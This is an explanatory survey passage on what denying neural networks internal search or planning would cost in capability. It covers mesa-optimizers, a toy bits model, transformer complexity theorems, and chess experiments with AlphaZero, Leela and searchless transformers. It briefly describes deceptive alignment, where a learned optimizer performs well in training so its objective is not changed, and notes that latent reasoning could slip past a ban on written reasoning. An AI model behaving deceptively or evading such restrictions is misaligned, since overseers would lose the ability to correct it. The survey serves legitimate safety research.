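# What it costs in capability to deny neural networks internal search and planning

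## What it means to deny a network search, and how the cost is measured

In artificial intelligence, search means generating several candidate actions, plans or answers, evaluating them and picking the one that scores best. Chess engines such as Deep Blue, which beat the human world champion in 1997, use search procedures that programmers wrote by hand. A neural network computes its output through layers of arithmetic, and training sets the numbers, called weights, that govern the arithmetic. Training can in principle produce a network that carries out its own search. Some AI safety researchers worry about such networks because the goal that steers the search may differ from the one the developers intended.

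One proposed remedy is to build networks that cannot search or plan internally. The capability cost of this restriction is the performance lost, or the extra computing needed to recover it. Nobody has measured this cost directly, because nobody has trained a competitive network that verifiably does no internal search.

### Networks that propose and code that searches

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, keeps its neural network separate from its search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The first is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a network with this output is called a policy network. The second is a number between −1 (a loss) and +1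 (a win) that estimates the result of the game, and a network with this output is called a value network. Running a position through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

The network can play by itself if the program always takes the move the network gives the highest probability. AlphaZero plays better because ordinary code around the network runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). This is called external search because it runs outside the network and uses the network's outputs. One round of the search, called a simulation, goes as follows.

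1. The code starts at the current position and walks down the tree of moves it has already examined. At each position it prefers moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy output rates as probable, and that have led to good values so far.
2. When it arrives at a position that is new to the tree, it adds that position.
3. It runs the network once on the new position and reads off the move probabilities and the value. (Older forms of MCTS played random moves to the end of the game here.)
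4. It carries the value back up the path and updates the average for every move on the way.

After many simulations, the code plays the move it has visited most, or picks a move at random with probability proportional to its visits. The policy output lets the search examine far fewer positions. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine it faced.

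Search also produced AlphaZero's training data. Silver and colleagues trained the network's move probabilities toward the visit proportions from the tree search, and its value toward the final result of the game. The network thus learned to approximate in one pass what the search had worked out over many passes. Storing the results of earlier search in a network's weights is called amortized planning.

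Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the idea much further. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in the positions of 10 million human games, about 15 billion evaluations in all, and trained transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict the results. Networks that act without external search are called "searchless", regardless of what they compute inside the forward pass. The term is slightly loose even with respect to external search, because their main player runs its network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value. It therefore still generates, evaluates and chooses between moves, one move deep. Their variant that outputs a move directly skips this step.

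Language models can get similar benefits by writing out their reasoning. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a forward pass for each token. In extended reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token becomes input for the next pass, so the computation can continue for thousands of passes, and the model can write several attempts, check each one and choose between them. Computation used to produce an answer, whether in a search tree or in written reasoning, is called test-time compute.

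### Mesa-optimizers and the idea of preventing them

The proposal to do without internal search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below). The definition concerns internal structure rather than behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

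The danger lies in the learned objective. If developers train an agent in mazes where every door is red, and reward it for reaching doors, it might learn to head for doors or for red things. Both objectives would score the same in those mazes, but an agent that had learned to seek red things would, among blue doors and red furniture, navigate skilfully to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse case, deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer models its own training and performs well there only to keep its objective from being changed.

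Developers could spare themselves the problem of aligning such an objective if no mesa-optimizer ever arose. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that it "might be possible to prevent mesa-optimizers from occurring in the first place". Their grounds were that training yields internal search under some conditions and not others, and that developers control several of those conditions. Simple rules play perfect tic-tac-toe, so training on tic-tac-toe has no need of a search. For harder problems they listed a number of levers:

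- train many narrow systems in place of one general one, which they thought might still be competitive;
- penalize running time, so that training works out good heuristics in advance and leaves less to compute later;
- limit the network's capacity, or its ability to store intermediate results from one step to the next;
- supply hand-written search, so that the network has less use for its own.

Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments on these hypotheses in the paper, and they described the conditions that lead to mesa-optimizers as "very poorly understood".

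The same reasoning makes the loss of capability the central question. If training tends to produce internal search where search scores better than stored heuristics, then a restriction that actually prevents search removes something useful. In tic-tac-toe, the restriction doesn't reduce capability, but only because there is no search to prevent. Hubinger and colleagues thought that heuristics alone did not scale to chess, Go and shogi, and they gave a toy model in which training favours search more strongly as the variety of situations a system has to handle grows. Real-world work is more varied than any board game, so the restriction could reduce capability most where the systems are most valuable, and a developer who adopted it would be competing against others who had not.

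The safety benefit is uncertain too. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a network that searches has enough structure for us to expect it to have a coherent objective, but they conceded in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. If a network without internal search can still pursue a bad goal coherently, the restriction improves safety less for the same loss of capability.

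### Four restrictions, from mild to strict

"No search" can mean at least four things, which differ in how far they reach into the network.

The mildest restriction is to forbid external search. An engineer deletes the tree-search code, or never writes it, and the network acts on its own outputs. This doesn't limit what the network computes internally. It may even work against the safety proposal, because hand-written search could make internal search less useful, so training without it may increase the pressure on the network to learn a search of its own.

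A stricter rule forbids extended reasoning, so a language model has to answer at once. But a developer can technically comply and still keep the long computation by moving the intermediate steps into a form nobody can read. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its hidden activations (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) back in as input, instead of the words of a chain of thought.

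A cap on sequential computation closes that gap because it limits how many steps can follow one after another, whatever form they take. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give a way to count these steps in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers each, then count the longest chain of operations between two points that a human can read, such as written tokens. The count is defined for the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model they calculated to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the smallest model's figure. In a recurrent network, which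 passes its hidden state from token to token, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

A model's measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates the depth of a model that refines a whole block of text over repeated steps. If the model's intermediate drafts are readable, its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they are not, its depth is greater by a factor of roughly the number of steps, which is usually 12 to 16 and at most 48. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a fixed rule for such cases in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Anyone who knows the design, the training recipe and the intended use can apply the rule to settle the depth before training begins, which would make a cap on depth fairly easy to enforce. Today's leading models may not be far from such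 a cap already. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including its flagship Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

As a ban on search, a depth cap has two gaps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow a model to compute indefinitely if it writes its steps down, so the cap limits the total length of computation only if extended reasoning is also banned. The cap also doesn't limit parallel computation. A wide, shallow network can score fifty candidate moves at once, and the cap only restricts how far ahead it can look from each. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the shallowest circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer, but they called this speculative.

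The strictest restriction is no internal search at all. A developer cannot verify this from behaviour alone. As Hubinger explained on the AXRP podcast, a network that searches and a network made of heuristics can give identical outputs on all the training data and differ only in new situations. The developer therefore has to examine the network's internals, but there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer" to check them against. A lookup table with a separately learned answer for every possible input would satisfy the restriction, but it would be useless for chess, where nearly every game soon reaches positions that no table contains.

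Researchers have run experiments on the first three restrictions, but the results do not directly carry over to the fourth, which the safety proposal needs. Some studies of network internals indicate that a searchless chess network that plays well may be looking ahead inside its forward pass, so a small loss without external search does not imply a small loss without internal search. The experiments can also overstate the loss, because a developer who rules out internal search may keep hand-written search and so avoid the loss that comes from removing it.

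### Search over the world and search over a chessboard

The fourth restriction may demand more than safety requires. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures "generalize to the real world". Such a network might compare different ways of changing the world, including how its operators would react, by how well they serve a goal it picked up in training. A chess network that checks whether a knight move loses the queen to the obvious reply is doing something much more limited, because the future states it considers are arrangements of pieces on a board. This is look-ahead, the use of representations of future moves or states to choose the present move, and it is weaker than search because it may follow only a single line.

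Denying a network only search over real-world outcomes for a learned goal might reduce its capability far less than denying it all search. The network could still work out chess tactics, find routes and check proof steps. Of the design choices in the 2019 paper, narrow training fits this aim best, because a network trained only on chess positions has no real-world outcomes to search over.

The line seems harder to maintain in a general system. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a system able to reason about optimization, for instance because it predicts what people will do, could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize. Some of the work that customers would most like to hand over, such as running a project, consists of comparing real-world outcomes. For that work, the restriction could only require that the goal come from the user's instructions and never from training, which would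 still allow the system to search.

### Three measures of cost

The most direct measure is the score lost at fixed compute: train and run two systems on the same budget, one of them restricted, and compare their results. In games the usual unit is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players implies an expected score. If the weaker side's rating is *d* points lower, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

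where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Take an invented engine rated 2,700 with its tree search and 2,400 without. The gap is 300, 10^(300/400) is about 5.62, and the expected score is 1/6.62, or 0.15. Over 100 games against its searching twin the restricted engine should collect about 15 points, which could mean 15 wins and 85 losses, or 30 draws and 70 losses.

Elo ratings are comparable only within the group of players that produced them. On the chess site Lichess, the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2,299 against bots and 2,895 against humans. Elo also assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, points out that in a game like rock-paper-scissors the ratings carry no information. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) adds that rating gaps must be additive. If A is rated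 300 points above B and B 300 above C, the formula gives C an expected score of about 3% against A, whatever their results against each other. Rating gaps in different games are not equivalent either, because, as Silver and colleagues note, frequent draws among top chess players compress the chess scale relative to Go's.

"Fixed compute" is the easiest part to get wrong. An engine that runs 400 simulations for a move makes up to 400 forward passes, while the same engine with its search off makes one. The 300 points in the example therefore reflect the loss of both search and nearly all the test-time compute. A fair comparison would use the saved compute for something else, perhaps a much larger network.

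A second measure, the compute needed to regain the score, avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose that each doubling of training compute adds 100 points to the invented engine's score without search. Three doublings, or eight times the training compute, would then close the gap. If each doubling adds only 50 points, closing it takes six doublings, or 64 times the compute. A developer facing competition would look at this figure because it can be converted into money and chips. The measure must specify whether it counts training or test-time compute, since a developer pays for training once but for test-time compute with every answer. A restriction that makes training more expensive but answers cheaper could therefore save money overall in a heavily used system.

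Finally, some tasks may become impossible with any feasible amount of compute. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect this under a depth cap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result on planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which each action leads to new states with certain probabilities. Ordinary computers can solve these problems in reasonable time, but if some widely believed conjectures are true, low-depth circuits cannot. They infer that a network of limited depth would have difficulty doing much planning within one forward pass. The result concerns problems that grow without limit, so it does not show at what problem size a particular network fails. It also applies only to circuits of feasible size, because a shallow but astronomically large circuit could list the answer to every possible input.

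An average score can hide a loss of this kind. If 95 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark need no search, a restriction that makes the other five impossible lowers the score by at most five points.

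## Theory: when searching beats stored heuristics

A network can act well in a situation because training stored a good response in its weights, or because the network works one out on the spot. In theory, search is worth having when there are too many different situations for training to prepare for each one. Hubinger and colleagues built a small model of this idea, and with a little algebra we can derive from it how much capability a network would lose if internal search were banned.

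### A toy model of training and search

The model measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so 20 bits pick out one option from about a million. Suppose training supplies *P* bits in total, which Hubinger and colleagues assume is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment consists of *N* different situations, or instances, and each needs its own policy (a rule for choosing actions). If all *P* bits go into stored heuristics, each instance gets *P*/*N* bits.

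Training can also produce a network that searches. Finding a search procedure that contributes *x* bits costs f(*x*) bits of training, which leaves *P* − f(*x*) for heuristics. But the network runs the search afresh in each instance, so every instance gets the full *x* bits. The total per instance is

(*P* − f(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the *x* that makes this total largest, with f(*x*) no greater than *P*. Without search the total is *P*/*N*, so a ban on search costs the difference between the two:

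*x* − f(*x*)/*N*.

This is positive when *N* is greater than f(*x*)/*x*. With fewer instances, a ban does not reduce capability, because it would be better to use all the bits for heuristics anyway.

In an invented example where *P* = 100,000 and a search procedure contributes 20 bits and takes 2,000 to find, the break-even point is 2,000/20, or 100 instances.

| Instances | Bits per instance without search | Bits per instance with search | Loss from a ban |
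|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 9,820 | none |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 118 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 29.8 | 19.8 |

As the number of instances grows, the loss levels off just below 20 bits, since a ban can't remove more than the search contributed, but the extra training needed to make up the loss keeps growing. To give 10,000 instances 29.8 bits each from heuristics alone, training would have to supply 298,000 bits, about three times the original budget. A million instances would require about 200 times the budget. In a varied environment, a developer could therefore find the lost performance tolerable but the extra training needed to regain it prohibitive.

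However, a bit has no fixed value in Elo points or money. For example, once a tic-tac-toe program plays perfectly, more bits don't improve its results.

### How far the assumptions hold

Hubinger and colleagues said that their model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The most important is that the instances share no structure, so nothing learned about one during training helps with the others. Real situations overlap, so a chess player who has learned to spot a fork (one piece attacking two others at once) can use that knowledge in many positions.

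The model can allow for some overlap between instances. If each bit of stored heuristics serves *k* instances instead of one, a ban costs *x* − *k*f(*x*)/*N*, and the break-even point rises by a factor of *k*. In the example with 10,000 instances, the loss falls from 19.8 bits to 10 if *k* is 50, and to zero if *k* is 100. Nobody knows *k* or *N* for a real task. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that *N* is somewhat vague, because an environment can have the same broad features throughout but random details, so the number of instances depends on the level of detail at which one counts.

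They also assumed that the amount of training needed to find a search procedure doesn't depend on *N*, because optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in every environment, though they granted that the amount would vary somewhat. This assumption is more plausible for the procedure itself than for the knowledge it needs. A useful search requires some way to tell which actions are available, what they lead to and how good the results are. AlphaZero uses a generic tree search, but it plays well because a trained network suggests moves and evaluates positions. If learning such knowledge takes a further *c* bits of training per instance, the loss from a ban is only *x* − *c* − f(*x*)/*N*, and search is never worthwhile if *c* is greater than *x*.

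The model also adds the two contributions as if they were independent. Good heuristics may already have ruled out the moves that a search would reject, in which case the search adds fewer than *x* bits and the model overestimates the capability lost without search. Good heuristics can also make a search more productive by pointing it at the right moves, as AlphaZero's policy output does, and the model then underestimates the loss.

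Finally, training may not find the best mix. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that improve the score. A partly built search algorithm may not improve the score, so training could stall before completing it. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. If training can't reach a search procedure, banning search doesn't reduce the network's capability, however useful the procedure would have been.

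### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues had another argument for internal search, which depends less on variety in the environment. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a compact way to encode a complicated policy. In their maze example, listing every turn on the route through a long maze takes a long description, while a general method for finding a path through any maze takes a fairly short one.

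Storing a maze route with 200 left-or-right junctions takes 200 bits, so storing routes through 1,000 such mazes takes 200,000 bits. A solver that tries paths and backs out of dead ends might take 5,000 bits, so it would be the shorter description for more than 25 mazes. If the route through one maze had more than 5,000 junctions, the solver would be shorter even for that maze alone. Strong enough pressure toward short descriptions could therefore produce a general maze solver from a single training maze.

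In chess, Go and shogi, a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works across an enormous number of positions. Shared structure therefore helps search as well as heuristics. Heuristics can use patterns that recur across positions, such as forks, and search can use the rules of the game, which are the same in every position.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objected that a short program can still take a lot of computation to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. A neural network must produce its answer using a fixed amount of computation and memory. Search uses some of both, which the network could otherwise use for a better policy, and Vendrov argued that gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to compensate. He expected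 search mainly in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes without shortcuts.

The human brain, the usual example of a learned optimizer, is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. Evolution had to specify the brain indirectly through a genome, which favored compact designs. Hubinger and colleagues noted that deep learning has no such bottleneck, because training sets the individual weights directly.

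If Vendrov is right, most networks do little internal search, and banning it would reduce their capability only slightly. But his conclusion depends on what counts as search. He defined search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that enumerating actions is only the crudest form of search. He described general search as a process that takes in a problem from some broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He pointed out that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov answered that someone who directly evaluates only a few dozen possibilities isn't doing much searching.

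How much capability a ban would remove depends on what counts as search. If a developer forbids only the enumeration of candidates, a network could still reason in the way Wentworth describes, so the ban might reduce performance little but would leave much of the dangerous capability in place. Forbidding everything that Wentworth calls search would mean giving up general problem solving.

### The minimal-circuit conjecture

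Pressure toward fast programs might work against search, even if pressure toward short ones favours it. A boolean circuit uses simple gates (AND, OR and NOT) to turn input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The intuition is that a search uses gates to evaluate candidates that it then rejects, and a circuit with the right answer built in could do without those gates.

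If the conjecture is true, the most efficient solution to a problem never needs internal search, so in principle a developer could ban search without any loss when the network runs. But the developer would still have to find that solution. The toy model suggests that this could take a great deal of computation, because training would have to do in advance all the work that search would have done later.

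Hubinger later argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a minimal circuit might not be safe either. He considered tasks such as classifying an image from a given set of training examples. A circuit could store the answers to all such tasks, but the storage would grow with every task added, while a learning algorithm does a constant amount of work per task. With enough tasks, he argued, the smallest circuit would have to contain a learning algorithm that searches for a good model and then runs it. The fastest search generally won't find the fastest model, so the model it finds need not be minimal, and a guarantee about minimal circuits would not cover it. If the learning goes wrong on one of the tasks, the whole circuit behaves badly on that task.

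The argument works only if learning is the most efficient method for some tasks. A commenter doubted this, arguing that the fastest program would have the right policies built in. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. Given enough different functions, he expected gradient descent to beat a table of stored answers, but neither he nor the commenter gave a proof.

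### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists have proved more about transformers, in theorems about serial computation, where each step needs the result of the one before. One example is working out where five cups in a row end up after a list of *n* swaps, each exchanging two cups. A person would follow the swaps one by one, remembering only the current arrangement, which is one of 120. A machine that works this way, with a fixed number of possible states, is a finite automaton.

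A transformer that answers at once passes its input through the same number of layers whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a network can solve only problems in the class TC0 if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Each gate can test whether at least a given number of its inputs are 1.

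TC0 contains the problems that enough processors working in parallel could finish in constant time, such as taking a majority vote among *n* bits. The cup problem is among the hardest in NC1, a class of problems solved by circuits whose gates take only two inputs each but whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Theorists generally conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0. If so, the cup problem is outside TC0, and no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for lists of every length in a single pass.

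The exact class depends on the precision of the arithmetic. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that transformers with a constant number of bits per number fall into a smaller class, AC0. Its circuits also have fixed depth, but their gates can't count or even compute a majority vote. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 limit to levels of precision far beyond anything practical, so more precise arithmetic seems unlikely to lift it. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without written steps place them inside TC0.

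Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that such transformers can't solve perfectly at every size, including planning, systems of linear equations, and satisfiability (whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true). The results for linear equations and satisfiability depend on unproven conjectures about complexity classes.

### What written steps add

The cup problem becomes easy for a model that can write down intermediate steps. It writes the arrangement after the first swap, reads it back, applies the second swap, and so on. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the model's power depends on the number of steps it may write.

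| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 | Majority vote |
| About log *n* | At most L, the problems that need working memory proportional only to log *n* | No known problem where the steps help |
| About *n* | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, and possibly more | The five cups |
| About *n*² | Also route-finding in directed graphs | Whether one can get from A to B by one-way streets |
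| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer solves in a time bounded by some power of *n* | Linear equations |

A few written steps therefore add little. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) summarizes a related result from Li and colleagues, who showed that up to log *n* steps leave the complexity class unchanged.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the positive results by showing that a transformer with *t* written steps can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes *t* steps in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the same two bounds. They leave a gap, because a problem that takes a Turing machine a million steps might need anywhere from about a thousand to a million written steps.

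Li and colleagues similarly showed that a transformer with constant precision and *T* written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers of constant size can solve basic mathematical tasks by writing out derivations in ordinary mathematical notation.

Extra tokens can help even when they carry no information. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) cites a 2025 result by London and Kanade that "pause tokens" strictly increase what a constant-depth transformer can compute. These tokens let the network do more work in parallel. But padding only lengthens the input, so the TC0 limit still holds if the padding grows no faster than a power of *n*. To get past the limit, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

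All the positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that much of the literature covers what transformers can express rather than what they can learn. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also rely on an idealized form of attention (the mechanism that combines information from different tokens) and on small changes to the standard design. Their upper limits hold without those changes.

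### Why the theorems give no price

These theorems are about serial depth, which isn't the same as search. The cup problem takes many steps but involves no choice between alternatives, while a shallow network can score many candidate moves in parallel. The theorems are therefore relevant to a ban on extended reasoning or a cap on sequential computation, but they can't be used to estimate what a network would lose if it kept its depth and somehow couldn't search.

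Even for depth, the theorems describe what happens as the input grows without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal warned that transformers might solve the listed problems easily when *n* is small. With the cups, even a large *n* can count as small, because a network doesn't have to follow the swaps in order. It can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and continue until a single rearrangement remains. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 rounds for a million. If each round took two layers, a transformer with 40 layers could in principle handle a million swaps in one pass. The theorem would still be true, because the network would fail on a long enough list, but users might never supply one.

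Other problems have no known shortcut of this sort. Li and colleagues give the example of iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. When the divisor is large and its factors are unknown, nobody knows how to do a thousand rounds in much fewer than a thousand successive steps. The same cap on depth could therefore have no effect on the cup problem but make iterated squaring impossible, even with inputs of the same length.

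The theorems also concern the worst case. Under their definition, a transformer fails to solve a problem if it gets even one input wrong, even if it answers 99% of realistic cases correctly. Some of the problems on the list are also too hard for systems with search. No known method solves every large satisfiability problem in a reasonable time, so a searchless network's failure on the hardest ones can't be attributed to its lack of search.

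The theory does not apply to chess, because the board always has 64 squares and *n* therefore cannot grow. To find out how much playing strength a chess network of realistic size loses with fewer layers, researchers have to train networks of different depths and have them play.

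## Game experiments: playing strength with and without look-ahead

Chess researchers have varied both the depth of a network and the amount of search used with it. Search is easier to vary, because anyone running an engine like AlphaZero can turn off its tree search and let the same network pick moves alone.

### The same network with search on and off

Ruoss and colleagues made this comparison alongside tests of their own searchless transformers. Their dataset of Stockfish evaluations, ChessBench, covers about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, which would have taken 8,864 days without parallel computing. The three main networks have 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters (weights). The networks could not rely on memorized positions, since only 1.33% of the test puzzles started from a position in the training data.

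They then held a tournament in which every pair of players played 400 games. The field included AlphaZero, Stockfish 16 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design.

| Player | External search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M | One move deep | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136M | One move deep | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270M | One move deep | 2,299 | 95.4% |
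| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One move deep | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Tree search | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | One move deep | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Tree search | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Tree search | 2,711 | 99.8% |
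| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Tree search | 2,935 | 100% |

Leela is 566 Elo points weaker when its policy network plays without search, and AlphaZero is 693 points weaker. By the Elo formula, Leela without search should score about 4% against Leela with search, and AlphaZero about 2% in the same comparison. The 270M-parameter transformer is 412 points below the Stockfish setting that supplied its training labels, so it should score about 9% against it.

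These gaps are for a search of only 400 simulations, which would have taken AlphaZero 5 milliseconds at the speed it reached in its 2017 matches. An engine with normal thinking time should be further ahead of its network without search than the table shows.

The size of the gap depends on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues also entered Leela on Lichess, where it played mostly against other bots and reached 2,620 with search and 2,224 with the policy network alone. That gap is 396 points, compared with 566 in the tournament, which means the policy network alone would be expected to score 9% against the version with search instead of 4%. But the Lichess ratings come from only 44 and 37 games, so the tournament figure is more reliable.

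The comparison also doesn't hold compute fixed. Leela's policy network took 4.3 milliseconds per move, and the version with search took 116. The value network is a closer match in time, at 117 milliseconds, and was still 440 points weaker than the search. Even this comparison somewhat favours the search, because the value network evaluated the legal moves one after another and would have finished sooner if it had evaluated them in parallel. It also used about 30 forward passes per move, against up to 400 for the search.

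### What one move of look-ahead adds

Only the two policy networks in the table play without any external search. The value networks, like the transformers, look one move ahead. Looking ahead adds 215 points over the policy network for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

Some of that gain may come from training instead of look-ahead, since the policy and value outputs learn from different targets. Ruoss and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by training three 9-million-parameter networks on the same number of examples. One learned to evaluate moves, one to evaluate positions, and one to predict Stockfish's best move. The first two play by comparing all the legal moves, and they scored 252 and 264 points higher than the third, which plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

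Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the labels. A best-move label records only the top move, not how good the others were, so the third network had less information to learn from. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full ranking of moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this. The difference of about 250 points is therefore better read as an upper limit on what one move of look-ahead was worth in that experiment.

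### Better networks and the size of the gap

Searchless play has improved considerably since that tournament. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts the links between squares to suit the position. Leela's earlier networks were convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring squares. *Transformer Progress* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) explains that information about a piece in one corner needs at least seven of these layers to reach the opposite corner. A transformer can connect the two squares in a single layer.

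Monroe and colleagues compared the new network, Leela-CF, with an older convolutional network of nearly the same size. They anchored the rating scale by setting the 270M transformer at its earlier rating of 2,299. The table also gives the computation per move in billions of floating-point operations (FLOPs).

| Network | Elo, policy (one pass) | FLOPs | Elo, value (one pass per legal move) | FLOPs |
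|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CNN, 195M | 2,096 | 12.5B | 2,168 | 249B |
| Leela-CF, 191M | 2,374 | 7.6B | 2,466 | 152B |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, 270M | – | – | 2,299 | 427B |

In a single pass, Leela-CF plays better than the 270M transformer, which uses about 56 times as much computation. Checking every legal move adds 92 points but takes an estimated 20 times as much computation, based on Monroe and colleagues' assumption of 20 legal moves on average. The better design therefore recovered more strength than a one-move search did, with a small fraction of the computation.

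But the better network also helps the engine that searches. Monroe and colleagues put both networks into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The new network added 112 points at the shortest limit, 111 at the middle one and 105 at the longest. Without search, the same change added 278 points to the policy player and 298 to the value player. The gap between play with and without search therefore shrank by roughly 170 to 190 points. It is unclear how large the remaining gap is, because the full engines and the bare networks played in separate tournaments.

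A plausible cause of this narrowing is that stronger networks make fewer mistakes for search to correct. The older figures fit this explanation, since AlphaZero's weaker policy network was rated 693 points below the same engine with search, and Leela's stronger one only 566 points below. The rating scale may also account for some of the narrowing, because about half the games between the full engines were draws, and frequent draws hold rating differences down.

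A developer who gave up search would still face engines that combine the same improved networks with search. Leela, using a Chessformer network with search, beat Stockfish to win an elimination cup in the Top Chess Engine Championship and won two of the championship's other events. Without search, Leela-CF's best rating was 2,466, about the same as the 2,470 that AlphaZero's 2020 version reached with 400 simulations. The ratings come from different tournaments with a common anchor, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that searchless chess is several years behind even light search.

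Bare networks are trained to guide a search rather than to play alone, but on current evidence this explains very little of the gap of several hundred points between playing with and without search. Leela's policy output, like AlphaZero's, learns to match a search's visit counts, which may not identify the best move to play without one. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a released Leela transformer further on games against itself, with no search in training or play. Their best version gained 16.6 points (±8.3) and scored 52% over 1,000 games against the original. They warn that the measured gain is probably a little high because they picked the winner from many configurations. However, they trained for only about 2,000 steps, so a longer run might achieve more.

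Predicting which move a human player will make is one chess task that hardly benefits from search. Monroe and colleagues report that an earlier 355M-parameter model, Allie, predicted 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it. Their own searchless model reached 57.1% with fewer than a quarter of the parameters. A ban on external search would barely reduce accuracy on this task, probably because human players often miss what a search would find.

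### How many layers a chess network needs

A cap on sequential computation limits the number of layers in the network and leaves the code around it in place. Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
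| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

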